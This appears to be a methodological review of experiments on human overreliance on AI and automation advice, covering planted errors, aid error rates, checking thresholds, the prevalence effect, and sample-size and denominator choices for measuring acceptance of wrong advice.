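Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI was especially likely to get wrong. The six questions included the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and what kind of animal Asenath's pet is in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. People who have seen a film might remember such details, but they rarely appear in the training data of a model trained largely on text. The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The table gives the results for participants who had no money at stake.

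| Study | How the AI's answer appeared | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% | no figure | no figure |
| 1b | Stored, on request | 44% | 3% | no figure | no figure |
| 2 | Stored, on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Stored, on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Stored, shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

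The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures are correct, but they come from different groups. The "I don't know" figures are from Study 1b, which had the largest drop. The accuracy figures are averages across Studies 2 to 4. The confidence figures are average ratings out of 100 from Study 2, where only 17% of answers were "I don't know" even without AI. The researchers suspect that asking people for their confidence encouraged them to guess.

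The figures also mix two kinds of change. In Study 3, wrong answers rose from about 41% of all answers to 88%. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points replaced "I don't know" and 17 points replaced correct answers. The 17 points are clearly overreliance, since people gave up answers they could have got right. The 30 points are more debatable. A wrong answer cost these participants nothing, so someone with no idea lost nothing by repeating the AI's guess. (In other groups a wrong answer did cost money, and people still said "I don't know" much less often with the AI than without it.)

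The answer key also has a small problem. The researchers treated all 18 stored answers, three for each question, as wrong. But one says the turtle in *Momo* is green, and another says the *Bend It Like Beckham* team wears white with dark blue trim. The key accepts "green" and "white". A participant who copied every stored answer could score about 11% on average (2 ÷ 18), slightly more than the 9% that people with the AI scored. Many of their correct answers may have come from the AI. If so, the experiments understate the damage done by advice that was actually wrong.

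One objection to choosing questions that defeat the AI is that they show its worst case, which can be far from the average. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, right advice produced a 25-point gain and wrong advice a 14-point loss. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would gain about 21 points on average (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 14). A study that used only the wrong answers would find a 14-point loss.

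Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. When advice is good, nobody can tell whether people who stop thinking for themselves are being careless or efficient. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results, because the advice in their study was almost always wrong.

This reply only partly works, because the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. They never learned which model it was, and stronger models answered most of the questions correctly. Someone who expects an AI to know more about films than they do can reasonably ask it, and under strategy-graded scoring much of this behaviour is not a mistake. It's harder to defend an average confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers that were right 10% of the time, but even that may reflect experience with better models.

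The two main findings therefore differ in how far they generalise. The fall in accuracy depends entirely on the choice of questions and would probably reverse with an AI that was usually right. The fall in "I don't know" answers probably depends much less on that choice, since participants had little way to tell whether the advice was right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this with a mostly accurate AI. A simple test would mix in questions that the model answers correctly.

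### Errors that are too harsh or too lenient

People may respond differently to a score that is too high than to one that is too low. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

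| Average distance from the fair mark | Proposed by a colleague | Proposed by AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, which is 22% of the 1.38-point gap when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. This result is weak evidence on its own because its interval includes an effect of 0.30, but a joint analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

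The list of right and wrong answers made these cases unusually clear-cut, since any teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. As Goulas and colleagues acknowledge, this isolates the effect of the label but leaves out the uncertainty of real marking. Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the proposal was too lenient, whoever had made it, but they may just dislike giving a student 2 out of 10. The experiment had no group that marked the same exercises without a proposed score, so we can't tell how much of either gap is overreliance.

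The difference is more certain than its explanation. Megalokonomou suggests, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". An analysis of the teachers' ratings of the grader seems to support this, attributing most of the effect to perceived ability. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking, and the paper also reports that they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI label made the grader seem more able.

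The direction of an error doesn't always matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no evidence that people without medical training, working on a simulated medical task, responded differently to an AI's false alarms and its missed cases. It notes that these participants may not have seen one kind of error as worse than the other, whereas doctors would. Teachers know what an unfairly low mark means for a student. If Goulas and colleagues had planted only harsh errors, they would have concluded that the AI label makes teachers more deferential, and if they had planted only lenient ones, that it makes no difference. Researchers should therefore plant errors in both directions and report the results for each separately, at least where participants have reason to care which way an error goes.

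## How does the aid's error rate change the estimate?

The error rate is the share of trials on which the aid is wrong. Researchers have set it from 12% in the flight simulator to nearly 100% in the film experiments. It affects the results partly through arithmetic and partly because people may treat an aid that often fails differently from one that seldom does.

### The arithmetic of the average

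An aid's average effect combines its benefit when it is right with its harm when it is wrong. If people gain G points of accuracy when the aid is right and lose H points when it is wrong, and the error rate is e, then

average effect = (1 − e) × G − e × H

Shaw and Nave had a chatbot give right or wrong answers to puzzles at random. They found a gain of roughly 25 points when it was right and a loss of roughly 15 when it was wrong (rounded to the nearest five). If those two figures stay fixed, the average effect depends only on how often the aid errs.

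| Error rate | Average effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | +25 points |
| 2% | +24 points |
| 10% | +21 points |
| 30% | +13 points |
| 50% | +5 points |
| 100% | −15 points |

The same behavior from the same people could therefore lead researchers to conclude that AI advice helps a great deal, hardly matters, or does harm. If researchers report G and H separately, readers can work out the average for whatever aid they have in mind.

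An experiment measures only G if the aid is always right and only H if it is always wrong. When the aid is always wrong, a participant who examines each answer and spots the mistake gets the same perfect score as one who rejects all AI advice on principle. Giving one group an aid that is always right and another an aid that is always wrong does not solve the problem, because the two groups then form different ideas of the aid. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to show each person some of both.

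The estimates in the table also depend on G and H staying the same when the error rate changes. Suppose people follow an aid more readily when it errs on 10% of trials than when it errs on 50%, so that G rises from 25 to 28 and H from 15 to 25. The average effect at 10% is then about +23 points, close to the +21 in the table, but each error does two-thirds more harm. Reweighting can therefore estimate an aid's average benefit fairly well even when it estimates overreliance badly.

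### The 70% threshold

By the same formula, an aid's average effect is zero when e = G/(G + H), which is 62.5% for the puzzle figures. By this estimate, the assistant would have helped people on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

Researchers who study automation often quote a much higher figure, 70%, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. The review covered 16 studies that compared people with an imperfect aid to people without one. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons from −2 to 2, depending mainly on whether the aided people did significantly better or worse, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

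Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts had to be. They replaced the scores with effect sizes (the difference between aided and unaided performance, divided by the standard deviation), because statistical significance depends heavily on how many people took part. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the aid's estimated effect was zero at 65% accuracy. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and the aid's accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in its effect.

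Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate. The analysis also included Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator study as a zero effect estimated from incomplete data, although in Skitka's NASA report the aided students had about five more correct responses than the unaided students. Rein and colleagues found that changing or removing the entries they had estimated made no real difference.

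There is little reason to expect a single threshold anyway. Someone who always obeys an aid is as accurate as the aid, so they break even when it is exactly as accurate as they are alone. Always obeying a 90% accurate aid hurts an expert who is right 95% of the time, but always obeying a 60% accurate aid helps somebody who is guessing. People who follow right advice more often than wrong advice can benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are. This is partly why the break-even point in the puzzle experiment was 37.5%, when unaided people solved 46% of the puzzles.

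Later work is consistent with a threshold somewhere around 70% reliability. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable and found that the two more reliable aids improved people's ability to detect signals. But the 70% figure is a rough average over certain tasks and people, so researchers can't use it to determine whether a new aid will help on a new task.

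### When checking pays

Whether people ought to catch an aid's errors also depends on how common the errors are. Suppose that checking a piece of advice costs c, that a check catches an error with probability d, and that an error which slips through costs L. Someone who never checks loses eL per case on average. Someone who always checks pays c each time and still loses e(1 − d)L to the errors that the check misses. Checking is the better policy when

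c + e(1 − d)L < eL, which simplifies to e > c/(dL)

If a check costs 0.05, catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs 1, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25%.

| Error rate | Average loss without checking | Average loss with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| 6.25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.150 |

A person who never checks an aid that errs 2% of the time will accept all of its errors. An experimenter would record 100% overreliance, even though this person loses less than half as much as a colleague who checks everything. If the aid errs half the time, never checking is a serious mistake. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded scoring is based on this reasoning, which means that an unchecked error in a laboratory with a 50% error rate is much stronger evidence of bad judgement than one in an office with a 2% rate.

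The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If the loss from a missed error is 10 instead of 1, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.6%, so the office worker should check after all. If a missed error causes the participant no loss, as in some of the film experiments, checking is never worthwhile.

Checks can also go wrong in the other direction, when a person "corrects" advice that was right. If this happens to 5% of right advice, the threshold in the example rises from 6.25% to about 12%. (The general formula is e > (c + fL)/((d + f)L), where f is the chance of spoiling right advice.)

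The estimate should also use the aid's error rate for the kind of case at hand. One aid, for example, was mostly right about daytime photographs and mostly wrong about night ones. If an experimenter plants errors at random, participants can't learn which cases to check.

### Do people respond to the error rate?

People rely more on an aid that makes fewer errors, at least in studies where they use the aid for one task while doing another by hand. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 such studies. The aids either raised an alarm or stayed silent, and in some studies participants could check the aid against raw information. When the share of alarms that were true rose by 10 percentage points, people obeyed alarms without checking about 7 points more often, and checked them about 5 points less often. They responded at least as strongly to the accuracy of the aid's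 silence. The figures for checking are less certain than those for obeying, because they come from only three studies for alarms and two for silence.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested how reliance changes with the error rate of a generative AI tool. Its 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Participants who bid at least a randomly drawn price paid that price and used the tool, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought using it was worth.

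The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. More errors therefore lowered the bids, but by 6 cents rather than 20. The weak response isn't necessarily a mistake, since participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their skill at it.

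The extra penalty the researchers had predicted for errors on easy diagrams did not clearly appear. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Errors on easy diagrams clearly lowered bids only among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, and only after five errors, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

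A bid shows whether people want to use a tool, but not whether they would notice when its output was wrong, because participants never had to accept or reject a diagram. Someone who pays less for a tool might still believe everything it produces.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less as an aid improves, a better aid could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua argues for this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using a mathematical model and a field experiment.

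In the model, an AI gives a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can follow the signal or make the effort to study the candidate, which always reveals the truth. As in the checking calculation, the recruiter studies a candidate only when the chance that the AI is wrong about that candidate exceeds the effort of studying, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Suppose that fraction is 0.1 and half the candidates are good. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter studies 80% of the candidates and makes the correct decision on 99.0%. With an AI that is right 87.5% of the time, the recruiter studies only 41% and makes slightly worse decisions, getting 98.4% right.

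The recruiter is still better off with the stronger AI. After subtracting the cost of effort, the average payoff per candidate is 0.94 with the stronger AI and 0.91 with the weaker one. Only an employer who cares about accuracy and not about the recruiter's time would prefer the weaker AI. The result also depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua made to keep the mathematics simple.

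Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the candidates' real mathematics scores were known. The recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each one whether they were right. The results come from the last 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and add each AI's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

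| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | no figure | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference in correct decisions was one point and could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the 75% group did better by about 0.2 points, which is borderline significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time when the AI is better, but weak evidence that their decisions suffer.

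Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI alone would have done ten points better than the recruiters who used it. Because each decision was a yes or a no, a recruiter could be right only by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and only one split of the decisions fits the averages in the table. With the 85% AI, recruiters accepted wrong advice in about 7 decisions out of 100 and rejected right advice in about 18. They accepted roughly half of the AI's errors, which is a lot of overreliance, but underreliance caused more than twice as many wrong decisions.

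By the same calculation, recruiters would have accepted only about 5% of the 75% AI's errors. That is hard to believe, since they were right just 72% of the time without help. Perhaps the AI's accuracy on those 32 applications was not quite 75%, or the paper counted "following" differently. Either would change the estimate a lot.

The comparison has two further problems. The two AI systems used different algorithms, so they presumably made mistakes on different candidates, and a difference between the groups may reflect the candidates as well as the error rate. The descriptions of the systems also differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Collins notes that the better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one was described as having performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the words had more influence than the percentages,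 and expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, though not necessarily the difference in time.

A researcher can avoid the first problem by giving every group the same few test errors and varying the advice on the other trials. In a session of 40 trials, everyone might see the same four wrong answers at the same points. If none, six or sixteen of the other 36 answers are also wrong, the aid's overall error rate is 10%, 25% or 50%. Any difference in how often the groups accept the four shared errors cannot be due to differences between the cases.

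### Constant and alternating reliability

Two aids with the same average error rate can produce different behaviour if one fails at a steady rate and the other has good and bad spells. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed this in two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment.

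Twenty-four adults flew a simulated aircraft on a computer. They steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The system normally corrected them, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants truthfully that the system was not completely reliable.

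The system caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The experiment ran for twelve blocks over four sessions, and the system was switched off for the last two blocks.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the other eleven the alternating group caught a significantly larger share of the faults that the system had missed. After the fourth block the alternating group was catching more than 80% of them, while the constant group's share stayed low. When the system switched off and everybody had to watch the gauges, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

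Alternation gave an average error rate of about 28%, between the constant rates of 12.5% and 44%. If only the average mattered, the alternating group's results should have fallen between those of the two constant subgroups. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who meet an unchanging system form a view of it early and stop looking. To their surprise, the researchers found no significant difference between the constant subgroups. But each subgroup probably had about six people, and the more reliable system missed only two faults per block for people to catch, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

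The effect also depends on whether participants have other tasks. In the 1993 work, participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the aid's reliability was constant. Researchers who ask participants to judge one piece of advice at a time, with no other task, may therefore see a smaller effect of the error rate than they would in a busy cockpit.

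Most experiments on AI advice keep the aid's accuracy constant throughout, the condition that made people least watchful in the simulator. People whose software changes with every update may be more like the alternating group, if they notice the changes.

### Stated and experienced accuracy

People can learn an aid's accuracy by being told it or by seeing the aid succeed and fail. The stated and observed accuracy can differ, and researchers who report only that "the aid was 85% accurate" leave out whether participants were told this figure or saw it in the aid's performance.

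Dell'Acqua told recruiters the AI's accuracy in the instructions, then let them test it on eight applications with feedback. But eight is a small sample. If the errors fell at random, 27% of the recruiters with the 85% AI would have seen no mistakes in those eight, and 34% would have seen two or more. Among those with the 75% AI, 37% would have seen one mistake or none. Many recruiters with the worse AI would therefore have seen fewer mistakes than many with the better one.

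Telling people how accurate an aid is seems to help them adjust. In an experiment, Schuler told some participants how likely the aid was to be right and left others to find out by using it. The informed participants changed their behaviour slightly faster.

Experience also includes only the errors people notice. Suppose an aid errs on 10% of cases and a participant, getting no feedback, notices half of the errors, so the aid seems to err on 5%. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 6.25%, so the participant would wrongly conclude that it was not worth the trouble. They would then notice even fewer errors, and the aid would seem even more accurate. A researcher can look for this by asking participants at the end how often they think the aid was wrong and comparing their answers with the true rate.

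### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

Many aids in everyday use err far less often than the aids in experiments. This matters because people tend to miss rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and in the reading of medical scans.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones, knowing in advance what proportion were blasts. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts. As blasts became more common, the miss rate fell and the false alarm rate rose. Pooling the students' judgements did not help at 10%, because a majority vote tends to be wrong when each voter is more often wrong than right.

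Someone monitoring a good aid is also looking for a rare target, the aid's errors. Participants in these experiments weren't judging advice, so applying the prevalence effect to aids is an inference, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a piece of advice has an odd feature that is four times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. If half of all advice is wrong, the chance that this piece is wrong is 80%. If a quarter is wrong, the chance is 57%. If only 5% is wrong, the chance is 17%, and it is sensible to follow the advice despite the odd feature. Epping and colleagues attribute the prevalence effect to cognitive bias. Some of it must be bias, but some of the shift towards "no" is what a careful reasoner would do when told that targets are rare.

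A laboratory experiment in which the aid has a high error rate will tend to understate the share of errors that people accept in ordinary use and overstate the number they accept per 100 cases. Suppose that the aid in the laboratory is wrong on 25% of cases and participants accept 30% of its errors, or 7.5 per 100 cases. If the aid in real use is wrong on 2% of cases, and people accept 60% of those errors because they so rarely see one, they accept 1.2 per 100. Multiplying the laboratory's 30% by the real error rate would predict 0.6, half the true number.

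The rate that people experience can also differ from the rate in the cases of interest. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave people feedback on these, and made blasts either 20% or 50% of them. People whose feedback images were 50% blasts missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled images.

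Practice trials probably work in much the same way. Filling them with errors, so that participants learn what an error looks like, may make participants more watchful in the main trials than the main error rate alone would. Practising with an aid that is never wrong may make them less watchful. Researchers should therefore report the error rate in both the practice and main trials, and say whether participants received feedback in either.

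## How many wrong trials and participants does an estimate need?

An aid with a realistically low error rate gives researchers few trials for measuring overreliance, because people can overrely only when the aid is wrong. Measures that take the participant's own first answer into account use even fewer trials.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 44 of those the physician's first answer was wrong too. In the remaining 48, about one per physician, wrong advice could lead a physician to abandon a right answer. Physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of these 48 decisions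 (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

The study's main finding uses even smaller groups. Physicians kept their right answer in 8 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the 8-of-23 rate is imprecise and could plausibly be from 17% to 53%.

### The precision of an acceptance rate

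Let p be the acceptance rate, the share of wrong-advice trials on which people follow the aid, and suppose that N people see k wrong-advice trials each. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, because some people trust the aid more than others do. The correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a person's response to one error gives no clue about their response to the next, and 1 if everybody accepts either all of the errors or none. The standard error of the acceptance rate is then

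SE = √( p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (Nk) )

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The table assumes p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3.

| Plan | Wrong-advice trials | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 people, 3 errors each | 66 | 41 | ±15 points |
| 27 people, 12 errors each | 324 | 75 | ±11 points |
| 200 people, 1 error each | 200 | 200 | ±7 points |

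The plan with 22 people has as many participants as the flawed-advice group in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The plan with 27 matches an experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions. The margins apply to plans of these sizes, not to the two studies' published results.

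The 200 people with one error each give a more precise estimate than the 27 people with twelve each, even though they supply fewer wrong-advice trials. Adding more errors per person soon stops improving the estimate. Even if the 27 people saw unlimited errors, the margin would still be about ±10 points, because they are a small sample of possible participants.

Researchers rarely know ρ beforehand. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) planned the sample for *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* to allow for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. Over that range, the margin for 27 people with twelve errors each grows from ±8 to ±13 points, while the margin with one error per person stays the same.

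Published figures allow a rough check of the table's ρ of 0.3. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, and some of them answered before they saw the AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with these participants, they switched to its answer 34.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 26 points between people. Each person probably disagreed with the AI about six times, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 19 points. The rest of the spread implies a ρ between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.3 may be a little pessimistic, although this check mixes right and wrong advice.

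Researchers who ignore ρ can greatly overestimate how much information their data contain. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives its sample size as 360 readings, which came from nine people reading 20 brain scans twice. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it falsely marked an aneurysm. Each set of 30 readings apparently came from three people reading ten scans each. If ρ is 0.3, each set carries about as much information as eight independent readings. The drop is large, and it was measured within the same readers, but three people are too few to show much about inexperienced readers in general.

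The margins also widen when participants never look at the advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants in the physician trial consulted the chatbot. If 15 of the 22 physicians with flawed advice consulted it, the margin for their acceptance rate grows from ±15 to about ±18 points. The margin for a difference between two groups of 22 would be about ±22 points, because it includes the uncertainty of both groups.

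### The cases are a sample too

The formula covers uncertainty about people, but the estimate also depends on which cases come with wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues showed all 298 participants the same 15 students, with wrong advice on the same four. The formula gives a margin of about ±4 points for this design (again with p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3), but that margin applies only to those four students.

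Suppose that acceptance rates differ between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly how much accuracy differed between listings in the used-car experiment. Four cases then contribute a standard error of 20/√4 = 10 points, and the margin for wrong advice in general becomes ±20 points. Ten times as many participants would still leave it at about ±20. If the researchers instead spread the errors over 40 cases, with each participant still seeing four, the margin would fall to about ±7. The ±20 assumes that the researchers know the standard deviation. If they had to estimate it from the four cases, the margin would be about ±32.

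An analysis that ignores variation between cases can also produce false findings. If the cases with wrong advice happen to be harder than those with right advice, the resulting difference is real for those cases, so adding participants makes it look more certain. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false positive rate can rise towards 100% as the number of participants grows.

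Judd, Westfall and Kenny drew attention to this problem in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Psychologists usually average each participant's answers over all the items and then test whether the averages differ, which treats the items as if no others could have been chosen. The three used invented data and well-known experiments to show that this substantially biases the results. The experiments included Daryl Bem's 2011 work, which reported evidence that people can sense the future.

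Their remedy is a mixed model with random effects for people and for items. It estimates how much people and items each vary around the average and includes both sources of variation in the uncertainty. *Choosing the correlation structure* says that random effects don't require strictly random selection, so researchers can pick items deliberately if they could have chosen others.

Spillner and colleagues included random intercepts for people and cases, which allow some people to be more trusting and some cases to be harder. But they were comparing two ways of presenting the AI's advice, and the effect of the presentation might also differ from case to case, which random slopes would allow for. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design justifies, and they warn in a 2011 draft that models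 with intercepts alone can inflate false positives "catastrophically". However, four wrong-advice cases are too few to estimate how slopes vary, so a better model doesn't remove the need for more cases.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out how the number of items limits what an experiment can detect. Suppose each item appears in only one condition and items account for 30% of the variation. By their formula, an experiment with eight items in all has at most about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, however many people take part. With 32 items, the limit is about 70%. They advise adding to whichever sample is smaller, people or items, which is usually the items.

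Rotation holds difficulty constant and also lets researchers use more cases without longer sessions. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants give 15 answers each. The study uses 15 items if everyone sees the same set, 45 if three groups of ten each see a different set, and 450 if each participant has their own set. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a similar approach with an AI aid, in which the researchers drew ten different sequences of 30 problems for each task.

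Repeating a study with the original cases can't show whether the result is specific to those cases. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use a new, and often larger, set of cases.

### Precision without a visibly bad aid

The easiest way to collect more wrong-advice trials is to make the aid wrong more often. In a session of 20 cases, one error is a 5% error rate, four are 20%, and twelve are 60%. People may rely less on an aid that is wrong in 12 of 20 cases, so the researchers would get a precise estimate of how people treat an aid too inaccurate for real use.

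Researchers can keep the aid's error rate low by lengthening the session. The table shows how many trials and participants are needed for a margin of ±5 points when the aid errs on 10% of cases, again assuming p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3.

| Errors per person | People needed | Cases per person | Cases judged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 10 | 3,850 |
| 4 | 183 | 40 | 7,320 |
| 12 | 138 | 120 | 16,560 |

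Lengthening sessions is an inefficient way to make an estimate more precise. The critical care physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that speed, 40 cases take about 70 minutes and 120 take three and a half hours, by which time tiredness would probably affect the answers.

Recruiting more people with one error each requires the fewest judgements, if researchers rotate the error across cases. But specialists are hard to recruit. Sivaraman and colleagues drew on lists of 1,691 physicians and offered $75 each, and 247 took part. With one error per person, researchers also can't see how people differ. If participants accept half of the errors, everyone may be accepting errors half the time, or half the people may be accepting all of them. Training the most trusting people would help much more in the second case, and researchers need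 at least two errors per person to tell which it is.

Researchers can also give wrong advice to only some participants, which is useful if they want to tell people truthfully that the aid is right 98% of the time. In a session of ten cases, one participant in five would then see a single error, so 1,000 people would supply 200 wrong-advice trials and a margin of ±7 points. The other 800 show how people respond to right advice on the same cases but add nothing to the estimate of how often people accept wrong advice. If researchers don't state an accuracy, they have less reason to limit the error to 200 people. If the error comes on the last trial, everyone has had the same experience of the aid until then, and researchers could show it to all 1,000.

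The physician trial showed aid errors to only 22 of its 44 participants, so the response to errors had to be estimated from those 22. They still saw an aid that was wrong half the time.

### Fixing the denominator in advance

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. For a study of overreliance, the plan needs to state the denominator of the overreliance rate, because the same answers can give very different rates. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 yes-or-no cases and the aid is wrong on five. That gives 500 trials with wrong advice. People's first answers are right on 300 of them, and on 90 of those 300 they switch to the aid's answer. On the other 200, their first answers already match the aid's, and they keep them.

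| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 90 of 2,000 | 4.5% |
| Trials with wrong advice | 290 of 500 | 58% |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer | 90 of 300 | 30% |

Published studies differ in which trials they divide by. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. This is the number of times an expert gave up a right judgement for wrong advice (38) divided by all 560 assessments made with AI. *From Text to Trust* (2025) divides by every task on which the AI was wrong, while *Adjust for Trust* includes only those on which the user's first answer also differed from the AI's. When a task has more than two possible answers, a first answer can differ from the AI's and still be wrong, so the plan must specify whether such trials count.

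Readers usually can't convert one measure into another. Raees and Papangelis list 13 studies that reported overreliance and nine that reported relative self-reliance, the measure Chanda and colleagues used. Only one study reported both.

The plan should also define what counts as following the advice. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, one group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment for each patient and chose from 14 to 16 options. They picked the recommended option in 26.8% of decisions and an option one step away in 33.2%, so they followed the AI 27% of the time if only exact matches count and 60% if adjacent options count too. Without the AI, they would have chosen those options 8.0% and 33.3% of the time, respectively. The advice added about 19 points under either definition, which is a good reason to preregister the difference from the unaided baseline as the main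 result.

Studies also need a rule for estimated rates that fall below zero or above 100%. *Beyond AI advice*, which estimates acceptance by comparing aided and unaided groups, replaces them with zero. Replacing negative rates raises the average and replacing rates above 100% lowers it, so the overall effect depends on how noisy the data are.

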